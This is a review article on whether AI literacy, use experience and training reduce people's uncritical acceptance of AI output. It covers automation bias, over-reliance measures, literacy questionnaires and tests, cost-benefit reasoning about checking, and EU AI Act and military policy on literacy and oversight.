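# Whether AI literacy and familiarity with AI reduce uncritical acceptance of AI output

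## Uncritical acceptance, AI literacy and familiarity: definitions and measures

Uncritical acceptance of AI output means adopting what an AI system produces without a check that could reveal an error. Researchers in psychology, education and human-computer interaction have asked whether people do this less when they know how AI works, have used it longer or have had lessons about its limitations. Their answers depend a good deal on what each study counts as acceptance and as knowledge of AI.

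In a recent British example, West Midlands Police gathered intelligence to support a decision to ban fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a Europa League match in Birmingham. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of parliament that the force did not use AI. He later apologised and told them that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot, according to the Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). Copilot is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text. LLMs sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, called hallucinations, and Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* uses that term for the invented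 match. The false claim was only part of the case for the ban, but checking a fixture list would have exposed it.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The term predates LLMs and comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. It covers errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. Putting the fictitious match into a police file was an error of commission. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software left it unmarked makes an error of omission.

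Most research on chatbots concerns errors of commission, which are much easier to study than errors of omission. If a chatbot summarises a contract and leaves out the penalty clause, every sentence of the summary may be true, so the reader has nothing false to reject.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Its rate is the number of wrong outputs accepted divided by the number of wrong outputs shown. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, and its rate is the number of right outputs rejected divided by the number of right outputs shown. Appropriate reliance means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the contrast to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who classed the misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures. The 2025 paper defines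 over-reliance somewhat more broadly than this section does, because it includes handing a task to a system that should not have been given it.

All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people's trust in a system may not match how they use it. An employee may follow a system they distrust because the job demands it, while somebody else may trust a system but still check its figures out of habit. Lower trust scores on a questionnaire after a lesson therefore do not establish that over-reliance has fallen.

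Uncritical acceptance and over-reliance overlap but are different. A student who copies a correct date from a chatbot without looking it up has accepted it uncritically, but an experiment would score the decision as appropriate reliance because the date was right. A doctor who checks a wrong diagnosis against two textbooks and still accepts it has over-relied without being uncritical. Experiments mostly record decisions and seldom record whether people checked the output, so they measure over-reliance, and readers infer from it how critically people were thinking.

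The rates also depend on being able to sort outputs into right and wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that LLM output is often partly correct, and that there is no accepted standard for judging much of the personal advice people ask for. The studies with the clearest numbers use questions with one correct answer, so their results are less certain to apply to an essay or a career decision.

### The advice-taking experiment

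In everyday use nobody records which AI outputs were wrong, so most researchers use a laboratory design called the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question alone, then sees advice from an AI system and may keep or revise the answer. The researcher knows whether the advice is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found this sequence in 20 of them. Four studies, including some of those 20, showed the advice together with the question.

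*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) illustrates the procedure. The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States through an online panel. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM. The researchers generated good and bad versions of it beforehand and randomly chose which version a person saw. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers, both before and after the advice.

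Participants chose the right LSAT answer 36.0% of the time on their own and 46.1% of the time after getting the LLM's advice. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the LLM had it, they would have scored 62.1%. They fell 16 percentage points short because they followed bad advice and ignored good advice.

For numerical answers, researchers often compute the weight of advice:

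weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Somebody who guesses 600 beans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it fully.

A simpler and very common measure is the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes a first answer after seeing advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. It measures how much the advice influences people, but not whether that influence helps them. Two participants who each switch in 30 of 100 trials have the same switching rate, even if one always moves from a wrong answer to a right one and the other always moves from a right answer to a wrong one. If a lesson about AI lowers the switching rate from 30% to 20%, participants may have stopped following some bad advice, some good advice, or some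 of each. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice, and they excluded from their review several studies that reported only measures of this kind.

Trials in which the person and the AI system agree from the start are also difficult to score. If a participant's first answer is wrong, the advice contains the same wrong answer, and the participant keeps it, researchers who score only final decisions count this as over-reliance. A newer scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and ten of the 22 reviewed studies follow, excludes such trials because the advice changed nothing. Bo and colleagues also excluded them, which removed about 13% of their LSAT trials. The choice is defensible, but it leaves out cases where a wrong output confirms a person's own mistake, which are probably among the hardest errors to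 catch.

The two-stage design also makes people think before they see any advice. Bo and colleagues chose it because they feared that paid participants with no stake in the task would otherwise accept nearly everything, which would inflate over-reliance. However, many people ask a chatbot a question without first trying to answer it themselves, so the design may understate how much they accept in ordinary use. The choice of participants is another limitation, since 20 of the 22 reviewed studies used lay people, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise.

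### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A fall in over-reliance can come about in two ways. People may become better at telling right output from wrong, or they may become less willing to accept output of any kind. Signal detection theory, a branch of the psychology of perception, offers a measure for each. Let H be the share of right outputs that a person accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Then

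d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The middle of the curve is z(0.5) = 0, and z(0.95) is about 1.64 because 95% of the curve lies below that point. Discrimination, measured by d', is 0 for somebody who accepts the same share of right and wrong outputs, and it grows as the two shares move apart. The acceptance threshold, measured by c, is 0 for somebody who is as likely to accept a wrong output as to reject a right one. A higher c means less acceptance, and people who accept most outputs have a negative c.

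A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. A user sees 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. Before any lesson, the user accepts 76 of the right outputs and 14 of the wrong ones. The user also rejects the other 6 wrong outputs, so 76 + 6 = 82 of the decisions are good. H is 76/80 = 0.95 and F is 14/20 = 0.70, which gives d' = 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. The table compares these results with those of two imaginary lessons.

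| | Before any lesson | After a lesson that only breeds suspicion | After a lesson that improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 82 | 70 | 88 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

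Over-reliance falls after both lessons, so a study that reported only over-reliance would make both lessons look successful. But only the lesson that improves discrimination helps. After the lesson that increases suspicion, the user rejects 20 outputs that they would have accepted before, and 16 of those are right. The user now makes 70 good decisions, while accepting all 100 outputs unread would give 80. After the lesson that improves discrimination, the user rejects ten additional outputs, of which eight are wrong.

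Here the lesson in suspicion also lowered discrimination, because the additional outputs the user rejected were almost random. Suspicion can do harm even when discrimination doesn't change. If d' had stayed at 1.1 while c rose to −0.3, the user would have accepted about 65 right outputs and 8 wrong ones. That makes 77 good decisions, which is still fewer than before the lesson.

How much harm suspicion does depends on how often the AI system is right. If the same user, with the same values of H and F, saw 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, they would make 62 or 63 good decisions both before and after the lesson that made them suspicious, so the count would show no harm. Experimenters often show wrong advice about half the time, as Bo and colleagues did on the LSAT questions, because they need enough errors to analyse. Lessons that make users suspicious look better there than they would with a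 system that is right four times in five. The value of d' does not depend on this proportion, which is a good reason to report it.

Some summary measures don't separate the two effects. Bo and colleagues use an appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. With the hypothetical figures, the ratio rises from 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, before the lesson to 0.75/0.50, or 1.5, after the lesson that makes the user suspicious. By this measure the user has improved slightly, even though discrimination has fallen and the user makes 12 fewer good decisions.

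Bo and colleagues found the suspicious pattern in an experiment. They gave some participants advice with the LLM's uncertain words highlighted, and gave others advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the LSAT questions, both groups rejected more of the bad advice than a comparison group did. They also used less of the good advice, though that decline was too small to rule out chance. Across the experiment, the interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

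Researchers have to apply a correction to calculate d' and c when a person accepts every correct output or rejects every incorrect one, because z then becomes infinite. Both measures also need a fair number of trials per person. Many experiments have only a handful, so researchers can estimate the measures for a group but hardly for an individual. If a study reports only H and F, a reader can still roughly calculate both measures for the group.

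### What studies mean by AI literacy

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and evaluate AI systems. The most widely cited definition is by Long and Magerko (2020), who describe it as "a set of competencies that enables individuals to critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate with AI, and to use it as a tool at home, online and at work. They list 17 competencies. Ng and colleagues (2021) reviewed 30 studies and identified four dimensions: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with ethical issues. Most later questionnaires and tests follow one of these two schemes.

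Both definitions include evaluation, and if critical evaluation is part of AI literacy, then literate people accept AI output less uncritically by definition. A study can test whether literacy reduces uncritical acceptance only if it measures something narrower, such as knowledge of how LLMs produce text, and separately observes what people do with wrong output. Studies have measured at least six such narrower things, often under the same name.

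**Tested knowledge** is AI literacy scored by questions that have correct answers. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* describes a German test with the question "What makes AI intelligent?" and four possible answers. The correct answer is that AI acts rationally to achieve a particular goal as well as possible, and one wrong answer is that AI has an artificial brain. Other items are more practical. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked Taiwanese teachers which of four classroom tasks calls for a high "temperature", the setting that controls how random a chatbot's answers are. The correct answer was brainstorming designs for game characters, and one wrong answer was listing the abilities of existing characters.

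**Self-rated literacy** is people's own judgement of their AI literacy. On the Meta AI Literacy Scale, respondents rate statements such as "I can operate AI applications" from 0 to 10. In rating another statement, "I don't let AI influence me in my decisions", they report on the behaviour that advice-taking experiments observe. Someone who had adopted a wrong answer from AI without noticing could sincerely agree with that statement.

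**Familiarity** means having heard of, read about or met AI, whether or not one understands it. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024), in *Meta AI literacy scale*, asked people how often they learn about AI from information they come across by chance, for instance in texts, podcasts or videos. A person can score high on such an item just by regularly seeing newspaper headlines about AI.

**Use experience** is how long and how often a person has used AI systems. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, measured it with two questions, about use at work and in private, on a scale from "almost never" to "daily". Koch and colleagues concede that the word "use" is vague in items like these, because respondents may take it to mean developing AI, attending a course on it or interacting with a system. Frequency also leaves out what people do with the tool, so two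 students who use an LLM very differently could both truthfully answer "daily". Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, contrasts a student who asks an LLM to test the claims in her own draft with another who builds a paper on whatever the LLM proposes.

**Training received** measures whether someone has been taught about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked the teachers in their study whether they had any prior learning experience in AI literacy, and 186 of the 288 in the main analysis said yes. A yes could mean a one-hour talk or a university course, and it doesn't show what the person remembers. An experiment that randomly assigns a lesson avoids part of this problem, because the researcher knows what the lesson covered and who received it.

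**Domain knowledge** is knowledge of the subject of the task, such as medicine or law. In an advice-taking experiment, the first answer, which the participant gives alone, also measures domain knowledge. Participants scored 36% on the LSAT questions, where guessing yields 20%, which shows that they had rather little knowledge with which to judge the advice. Studies that don't collect a first answer usually use the participant's profession as the measure instead.

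### The main questionnaires and tests

The first measures of AI literacy relied on self-rating, and most still do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a single-author preprint, cites a 2024 systematic review that found 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 were questionnaires and three were tests. Several new tests have appeared since. The table lists instruments that recur in the literature.

| Instrument | Method | Items | Content |
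|---|---|---|---|
| AI Literacy Scale (AILS) | Self-rating | 12 | Awareness, use, evaluation, ethics |
| SNAIL, a scale for non-experts | Self-rating | 31 | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application |
| Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) | Self-rating | 34; short form 10 | Using, understanding and detecting AI, ethics; also creating AI and confidence in handling it |
| AI literacy test by Hornberger and colleagues | Test | 31 | Uses and capabilities of AI, legal and ethical questions |
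| Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT) | Test | 20 | The four dimensions of Ng and colleagues, applied to generative AI |
| AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) | Test | 51; short form 12 | Understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, ethics, generative AI |

Markus and colleagues built the AICOS because they saw weaknesses in earlier tests. Several had been tried only on small groups or on one kind of person, such as school pupils or university students, and there was often no evidence that scores correlated with anything outside the test. The team collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, cut them to 107, tried those on 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51. Self-rating scales have weaknesses too. When Koch and colleagues gave the AILS to 149 people, answers to the three ethics items were so weakly related (a reliability of .35, where researchers usually want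 at least .70) that their sum can hardly be said to measure one thing.

A sound test of knowledge may still predict behaviour poorly. Verí reports that GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-rated proficiency did. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a general knowledge test with a test made of realistic work scenarios. The scenario test better predicted performance on two applied tasks, while the knowledge test did better where people had to explain their choices in their own words. None of these instruments directly records whether a person accepts wrong output during a task.

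Self-report can come closer to that if it asks about habits instead of ability. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which Verí also describes, has 13 items about verifying output, wanting to understand it and reflecting on it. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. The doubts about self-report therefore concern people's ratings of their own competence, not everything they report about themselves.

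### How weakly self-ratings and test scores agree

If self-ratings measured knowledge, people who rated themselves highly should also do well on tests. Researchers usually measure this agreement with the correlation r, which is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation.

Koch and colleagues gave the MAILS and the Hornberger test to 120 working adults in Germany. Self-ratings on the MAILS correlated .21 with test scores, accounting for about 4% of the differences in those scores. The self-ratings correlated more strongly, at .49, with how much people used AI. The part of the MAILS that contains the item about not letting AI influence one's decisions correlated .05 with test scores.

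Later and larger samples gave even lower correlations. Verí reports r = .04 between self-ratings and the full AICOS among the 514 adults, and r = .05 for the short form, whose overall sample was 2,131. Verí pooled these two results with that of Koch and colleagues and obtained r = .055, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−.047 to .156). These results call for caution because all three studies come from one research programme in Würzburg and use some version of the MAILS. In addition, the short-form study, which carries about three quarters of the weight in the pooled figure, reports a significance level that does not fit its stated sample size.

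Zhang and colleagues, working outside that programme, wrote a questionnaire and a test on the same four dimensions and gave both to the 288 teachers, so a mismatch in content could not easily explain a low correlation. The 12 correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Teachers misjudged themselves in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves high but scored lower, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average.

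Imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain why the AICOS, a knowledge test, and the short MAILS, a questionnaire, correlate at only .04. Adjusting for their published reliabilities would raise the correlation only to .05. Each instrument also agrees with others of its own type. The AICOS correlates .58 with items from other knowledge tests, and the MAILS correlates .85 with the overall score of a rival questionnaire.

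Researchers disagree about what the low correlation means. Koch and colleagues expected a strong correlation, because two measures of the same construct should agree, but they took even .21 as support for their questionnaire. A few months later, Markus and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, took the opposite view: a correlation with self-ratings above .20 would have counted against their new test. The second view fits the data better, since self-rated literacy seems to measure mostly confidence and use. Metacognitive accuracy, or how closely people's judgement of their own performance matches that performance, is a separate matter that bears on whether high self-ratings go with overconfidence. The first thing to check in a study that reports an effect of "AI literacy" is whether it tested participants or only asked them to rate themselves.

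### Some hard cases

A sales manager might draft her emails with a chatbot every day for two years and still believe that it looks up each answer in a database. Her use experience would be high, but her tested knowledge would be low. If she resembles the people in the German samples, she would rate her own literacy fairly high, because frequent users tend to. Studies could therefore correctly classify her AI literacy as high or low, depending on how they define it.

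People who refuse to use AI on principle also complicate the measurement of over-reliance. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and found that about 13% declined to use AI for ethical reasons. In an experiment, such people might reject every output. They would then score zero for over-reliance, the best possible score, whether or not they could recognise an error.

People with domain knowledge may also fail to check AI output. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the American lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that an LLM had invented. Looking up cases is ordinary legal work, so the lawyers knew how to find out that these did not exist. If a lesson about hallucinations had helped them, it would have done so by prompting them to look.

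The reverse case is a machine-learning engineer who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. She would score near the top on any test in the table. She knows that an LLM can state a falsehood as confidently as a fact, but this applies equally to every answer, so it does not help her judge whether this one is false. She may become warier of all medical answers, which raises her acceptance threshold without improving her discrimination. If she also checks the official product information, she has a real chance of catching the mistake. A pharmacist who had never heard of language models might catch it immediately. A study that found that pharmacists accepted fewer wrong answers than engineers would have measured knowledge of medicines. Testing the effect of AI literacy would require comparing pharmacists who differ in what they know about AI.

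## Why knowing about AI should make people more critical, and what the argument assumes

People who know that an LLM can invent facts have a reason to look up what it tells them, and people who look things up will find some of the inventions. Most arguments for teaching AI literacy rest on this reasoning. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The user knows that AI systems err, and on what kinds of question.
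2. The user remembers this while looking at a particular output.
3. The user judges that a check is worth its cost.
4. The user can tell right from wrong once checking.
5. The user's suspicion falls mainly on wrong outputs, and not on all outputs alike.

The first four premises are steps, and a user who fails at any of them accepts the error. The fifth is about correct outputs that a suspicious user might reject. People can also catch errors through domain knowledge, but the premises cover only the errors they catch because they know something about AI.

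### How the steps multiply

Suppose that the four steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. These numbers are hypothetical. Each one is the chance that a step succeeds when the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of catching an error is their product:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.23

The user catches about 23% of the errors, although no single step fails more than 40% of the time. The table shows the share of errors the user would catch if a lesson improved only one step.

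| Step | Probability before the lesson | Errors caught if it rises by 0.1 | Errors caught if it rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI systems err | 0.9 | 25% | 25% |
| Remembering it during use | 0.6 | 26% | 38% |
| Judging a check worth its cost | 0.7 | 26% | 32% |
| Telling right from wrong | 0.6 | 26% | 38% |

A lesson that gives every user this knowledge raises the share from 23% to only 25%, because nine in ten already had it. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 4,500 decisions on wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small gain. A small study could therefore find no effect even if the lesson worked as intended.

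The same arithmetic can also support the case for AI literacy, since a course that raised all four probabilities by 0.1 would bring the share to 39%. Whether a lesson is likely to help therefore depends on which steps it improves, and a lecture on how LLMs work mainly improves the first.

### Knowing that AI systems err, and remembering it

The first premise may already hold for most users, since chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes and hallucinations have been in the news for years. But knowing where a system errs is much more useful than knowing that it sometimes does, and a lesson can teach people where. Ibrahim and colleagues write that even skilled professionals over-rely on AI in some circumstances, including when they have had limited education about where systems are error-prone or over-confident. Such lessons go out of date as models change. Somebody who learned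 in 2023 that chatbots are poor at arithmetic would probably now be suspicious of the wrong things.

It is harder to ensure that people remember the lesson when they need it. An employee who takes a course in March has to recall it on a busy afternoon in June, and nothing in the output will prompt them, because fabrications read as fluently as facts. A long run of correct answers may make the lesson seem even less relevant.

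A defender of AI literacy can answer that training builds habits, which don't depend on recall. A bookkeeper who adds up every column twice does not first think about how people miscount. Software can also show a reminder next to the output. These are good answers, but in both cases the benefit comes from the routine or the reminder rather than from knowledge. An employer could require staff to open every cited source, and they could do so without knowing how an LLM produces text.

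### Whether a check is worth its cost

Even a user who remembers that the output may be wrong can reasonably decide not to check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give the main account of this decision in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat over-reliance as a choice between two strategies: engaging with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI system's answer, or simply relying on the system. People weigh the effort and time each strategy takes against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it, and adopt the one that seems to offer more. Earlier researchers had often attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first answer a person sees, or to a general aversion to mental effort.

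Vasconcelos and colleagues used this account to explain why, contrary to experimenters' expectations, people mostly did not accept fewer wrong answers when the AI system gave reasons for them. The researchers suggested that checking an explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading comprehension test, for example, working through the system's explanation can be as tiring as reading the passage. An explanation should help only when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task oneself.

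They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI equally with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, those who received explanations over-relied less than those who received only the answer. Two further studies varied how hard the explanations were to understand, and easier ones reduced over-reliance more. In a study of 114 people, over-reliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. The last study measured how much money an explanation was worth to its 76 participants, who valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

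These results are good evidence that people adjust how much they check to what checking costs and earns. They don't establish that every acceptance is a deliberate decision, since a habit can respond to incentives too. None of the studies varied what participants knew about AI, so their relevance to literacy has to be worked out from the theory. One way to do so is to write the decision as an inequality, which simplifies the published account. A check is worthwhile if

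p × s × L > C

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss this would avoid, and C is the cost of checking.

An accurate lesson about AI errors can lower people's estimate of how often outputs are wrong, even though such lessons are supposed to raise it. If an error would cost a shop owner £200, and half an hour of checking costs £12 and reveals 60% of errors, she should check when she thinks more than 10% of such outputs are wrong. She checks if she believes that 20% are wrong. If she then learns, correctly, that the figure is 5%, she stops, and by her own reckoning she is right to do so. Some uncritical acceptance is therefore a sensible use of time, and a literacy course that taught accurate error rates would leave it unchanged or even increase it.

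The person who decides whether to check may not be the one harmed by the error. A police officer who doesn't look up a football fixture mentioned by an AI saves a few minutes, while the supporters who lose their tickets bear most of the harm. Knowledge of AI doesn't change that imbalance, but supervision or a rule about sources might.

AI literacy is more likely to help by making checks quicker. Someone who learns to paste a case name into a court database can test a citation in under a minute, which makes checking worthwhile even when errors are rare. On this view, the most valuable part of a lesson may be a quick way to verify output.

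### Checking without the knowledge to judge

Anyone who traces a route through one of the mazes can see whether it leads out, but many questions that people ask a chatbot cannot be checked so directly. For example, a tenant might ask an LLM whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The LLM answers that he may not and cites three court decisions. She knows that LLMs invent citations, remembers this, and thinks the deposit is worth an hour of her time. She searches a public database, finds two of the decisions, and discovers that the third does not exist.

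Her AI literacy has helped her so far, but she still has to find out whether the two real decisions support the claim, whether a higher court has overruled them, and whether they apply to her kind of tenancy. Knowing how an LLM works does not help with any of this. If the legal conclusion is wrong, she will probably accept it, perhaps with more confidence than before, because she has removed the invented case and seen that the other two are real.

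A reminder might have been enough for the lawyers who filed invented citations, but it would not be enough for the tenant. Her difficulty also affects whether she checks at all, because a person who expects to learn little from checking has less reason to do it.

AI literacy could still protect the tenant, even if she can't judge the legal point herself, by helping her recognise when to ask someone with domain knowledge. The invented case gives her a strong reason to consult a housing adviser. This benefit depends on her finding an adviser she can afford. It also depends on her metacognitive accuracy, because she has to notice that confirming a case exists doesn't confirm what it decided.

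### Suspicion of right answers

Knowing that any output could be a hallucination doesn't help people decide which outputs to doubt. Short lessons about AI's limitations therefore risk making people suspicious of everything.

General suspicion can lead a user to reject right outputs as well as wrong ones, and the hypothetical rates given above can be used to estimate the net effect. At those rates for knowing, remembering and judging a check worthwhile, a user checks 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, of all outputs. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, the user checks about 30 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Checking reveals 60% of the errors among them, or between four and five. If the user also mistakenly rejects one in ten of the right outputs checked, three right outputs are lost, and the 38 checks yield a net gain of only one or two correct decisions. If the system is right 90 times in 100, the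 same user catches about two errors and rejects about three right outputs, so accepting everything unread would have been slightly better.

Suspicion works far better when it is directed at the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 100 outputs contain citations, and that 15 of the 20 errors are among them. A user who checks only those 30 catches nine errors and wrongly rejects one or two right outputs. This is why the first premise includes knowing which kinds of question the system tends to get wrong. The defender of literacy can add that a reliable check also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Somebody who doubts every answer, but rejects one only after a trustworthy source shows it to be wrong, will lose time but reject few right answers.

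Making people think harder does not necessarily make them more selective about which AI output they accept. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see the system's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.

Rejecting correct output can have grave consequences. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. *What is Human in Judgment*, their paper, presents the case as an example of algorithm aversion, a premature distrust of automated advice. Training that taught only distrust could encourage this kind of mistake.

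### The beginner's bubble

The objections so far are that knowledge may not help. A rival argument is that a little knowledge can do harm, because it increases people's confidence faster than their skill. The main evidence comes from psychology research that did not involve AI. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) reported six studies of how confidence develops in people new to a task.

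Four of the studies used a learning task in which each of several clues is an imperfect guide to the answer. For example, participants might learn to diagnose fictitious "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. No participant could know anything about these diseases beforehand, so the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy from the first patient onwards.

Participants were not overconfident at the start. They averaged 55% correct and estimated their own accuracy at 50%, according to a second-hand account by Duke in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*. After a few cases, confidence rose far faster than accuracy, a surge that Sanchez and Dunning call the "beginner's bubble". They traced it to the error-filled theories that participants eagerly formed from very little experience. Later cases contradicted these theories and forced participants to revise them. Confidence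 then levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, before confidence began to rise again.

This differs from the better-known Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who know least overrate themselves most. *The psychology of being a beginner*, a later review, distinguishes rank beginners, who know nothing, from beginners who have learned some but not much. In the zombie tasks, complete novices were fairly modest and became overconfident after learning a little. An hour's introduction to AI gives rank beginners a little knowledge, which is when the bubble of overconfidence would form.

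With AI, for example, someone who tries a chatbot on ten questions and sees it fail on two about local history may conclude that it is unreliable on obscure subjects and safe on common ones. That conclusion is partly true, but it leads the person to stop checking answers about common subjects, even when those answers are wrong. Confidence can also make people check less if they believe they would notice a mistake without looking anything up.

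The result may not carry over to lessons about AI. Participants in the zombie tasks became overconfident about their own diagnoses, whereas a lesson about hallucinations is meant to lower confidence in a chatbot's answers. They also learned by practising, while a lesson can warn people in advance against hasty theories. However, the participants later saw cases that contradicted their theories. A chatbot user often never finds out that an accepted answer was wrong, so a mistaken theory about the system could last much longer than one about zombies.

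The two arguments predict different patterns. If knowledge simply makes people more critical, over-reliance should fall steadily as knowledge grows. If there is a bubble, over-reliance should rise and then fall, so people with a little knowledge should over-rely more than people with none. A study that only compares "low" with "high" literacy could miss this pattern, because the low group would mix complete novices with overconfident beginners. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for the bubble with military AI in nine countries.

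### Laws and policies that rest on the argument

Legislators have nonetheless acted on the literacy argument. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The original text required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them (reproduced in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025).

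The EU has since weakened this duty. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment's preamble explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The preamble still calls developing AI literacy "crucial" and does not dispute that literacy leads to informed decisions.

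The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition is mostly about knowledge and does not mention checking an output, though "skills" could include that. Official guidance has a similar emphasis. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 set of questions and answers written before the amendment and reproduced by the law firm Sidley, advised that employees who write or translate text with ChatGPT should be told about specific risks such as hallucination. It also advised that people with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate, depending on the tool and their qualification. By that standard, an AI engineer might need no further training before relying on a chatbot in a field she knows nothing about.

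The Commission recognised that information alone may not be enough, and warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective. But it did not require organisations to measure what employees know. *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that organisations record what training they gave and to whom, and regularly evaluate whether it met its objectives. An organisation could follow that advice without observing how its staff respond to a wrong output.

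Article 14 of the Act explicitly addresses automation bias. It concerns high-risk systems, such as certain systems used in recruitment or policing, and requires providers to deliver them in a way that lets human overseers do their job. The European Commission's *Article 14* says overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. These requirements correspond closely to knowing and remembering. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output and to disregard or override it, but they may still lack the time or domain knowledge to find an error.

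For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the article instead bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because the check is compulsory, it does not depend on overseers remembering their training or deciding that it is worth the effort.

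*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer with 40 cases to clear in an hour may be aware of automation bias and still approve nearly everything. The Act places separate duties on deployers, who must ensure that staff overseeing high-risk systems have sufficient training. The 2026 amendment left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. There is therefore no experience yet of how the awareness requirement works under the Act.

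Military policy relies on the argument even more openly. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* says that states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, so that they can exercise sound judgement in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The United States developed the declaration, which is not legally binding, and presented it in The Hague in February 2023, according to a commentary of the same title by the Lieber Institute (2023). Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024, as Kahn and colleagues report. Its provision on training assumes that understanding a system makes people less biased in using it, without explaining how.

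A May 2025 draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons is less specific. It calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, which could mean training, a slower procedure or a compulsory second opinion.

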